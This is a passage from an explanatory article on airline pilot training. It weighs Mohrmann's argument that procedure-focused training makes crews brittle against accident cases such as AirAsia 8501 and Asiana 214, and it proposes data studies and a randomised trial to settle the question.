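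The varied group was not significantly faster at this than the other group, averaging 118 seconds against 136. Half an hour of varied practice with engines and rudders did not produce a general skill at spotting faults. An airline that wants pilots to recognise false data will probably have to vary the false data in training, for example by making the airspeed reading freeze on one occasion and drift on the next.

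### Routines for startle

A startled pilot may act before thinking, so some airlines teach a short routine for regaining composure. In 2020, Landman and colleagues tested a four-step routine: calm down, observe, outline and lead. Pilots who had learned it tended to make better decisions than a comparison group, but to respond less well in the first moments, when the aircraft needed immediate attention.

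A pause can be harmful or harmless, depending on the fault. West Air Sweden 294 was in level flight when its autopilot disconnected. If the captain had held the controls still for ten seconds, the aircraft would probably have stayed close to level while the pilots compared their horizon displays. On the 737 MAX, ten seconds was enough for a complete MCAS activation. A pilot cannot know at the start which kind of fault has occurred, so the routine has to begin with controlling the aircraft.

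The guide from the Man4Gen project follows that order. In the version that Flying, an aviation magazine, adapted for private pilots, the crew first stabilises the flight path, deals with immediate threats and makes a short-term plan to gain time. The crew then tries to identify the situation and, if several explanations remain, prepares for the worst. It also checks what each later action has achieved or revealed. Edzard Boland of NLR told the magazine that people do not make structured decisions instinctively and need thorough training to do so.

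### Does training for compliance make crews brittle?

In *Solving the brittleness problem*, Mohrmann (2026) extends these findings into a criticism of airline pilot training in general. The accident rate fell by 60% between 2001 and 2019, to 1.13 per million flights, and Mohrmann credits much of this to standard procedures and training that rewards following them. But he argues that reliable aircraft and constant procedures give pilots little practice in reasoning about problems that no procedure fits, and that newer aircraft are harder to understand. Crews trained and aircraft designed this way perform very well in foreseen situations but fail suddenly outside them, which Mohrmann calls brittleness.

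He would keep procedures but reverse the starting assumption. A crew should treat a problem as unclear until they have reason to think it is simple, and use checklists partly as tests whose results tell them more about the aircraft. He thinks overestimating the complexity of a simple fault is less dangerous than underestimating that of a complicated one. He also wants a single pilot role that always combines compliance and improvisation, because pilots who spend their careers complying will not be able to switch in an emergency.

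His evidence is a reading of seven well-known flights, some of which support the other side at least as well. In 2014, on AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320, a cracked solder joint repeatedly set off a rudder limiter fault message. After following the prescribed reset several times, the captain reset two flight computers with their circuit breakers, an action Airbus did not list as permitted in flight. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled, stalled and fell into the sea. On Asiana flight 214, which hit a sea wall at San Francisco in 2013, the crew had used an autoflight mode outside their airline's approach procedures, and the autothrottle stopped protecting their speed.

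Mohrmann attributes the AirAsia captain's action to an abrupt switch from compliance to creativity, without enough checking in between. This explanation may be right, but it makes his theory hard to test. Almost any accident would fit the theory if a crew that crashes while following a procedure counts as brittle and a crew that crashes after departing from one counts as having adapted badly. He acknowledges a related problem, that people tend to call the same kind of departure a merit or an error depending on how the flight ended.

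The case for compliance is that a procedure lets a frightened crew use reasoning that someone else did calmly, in advance. For example, the unreliable-airspeed procedure gives pilots something to do about an ambiguous fault without having to resolve the ambiguity. Mohrmann himself says that adaptive reasoning takes much more mental effort than following a procedure, and that relying on it too much would overload crews. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a pilot named Green wanted the next generation of teamwork training to put more weight on self-discipline in following procedures and on closer monitoring of the automation.

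Standard procedures can also hold back aircraft design. In a February 2013 email that Boeing later gave to Congress, an employee wrote that adding synthetic airspeed, which is calculated without the pitot tubes, would drastically change the MAX's unreliable-airspeed checklist. Making synthetic airspeed standard would probably threaten Boeing's aim of keeping pilots' conversion training at "Level B", which required no simulator. The MAX entered service without synthetic airspeed. This was a commercial decision about training, so it does not show that following procedures makes pilots less capable.

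The fall in the accident rate cannot settle the argument, because engines, terrain warnings and air traffic control improved over the same years. A particular airline's lack of accidents cannot settle it either. *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft* (Petitt, 2018) points out that managers who measure safety by the absence of accidents will never have figures that justify better training. Perez Gago (2025) studied pilots' responses to system failures in final investigation reports from 2000 to 2024. These reports can show what went wrong and how often it recurs among investigated events, but investigators never see most failures that crews handle well.

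Airlines could supply the missing cases from routinely recorded flight data. Researchers would need every flight with, for example, a lasting disagreement between airspeed readings, and records of what the crew did and how the flight ended. They could compare crews who followed the procedure with those who departed from it before looking at the outcomes, so that hindsight did not bias their judgment of who had adapted well.

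A randomised trial would be more direct. Crews would receive either conventional or varied training and return months later to face three kinds of failure: one that a checklist fits, one that no checklist fits, and one in which improvising is dangerous. If Mohrmann is right, the varied group should do better when no checklist fits and no worse on the other two kinds, whereas the defenders of compliance would expect it to make more errors on those two. Researchers would need about 200 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 20% of crews to 10%, but the simulator experiments so far have used about a dozen.
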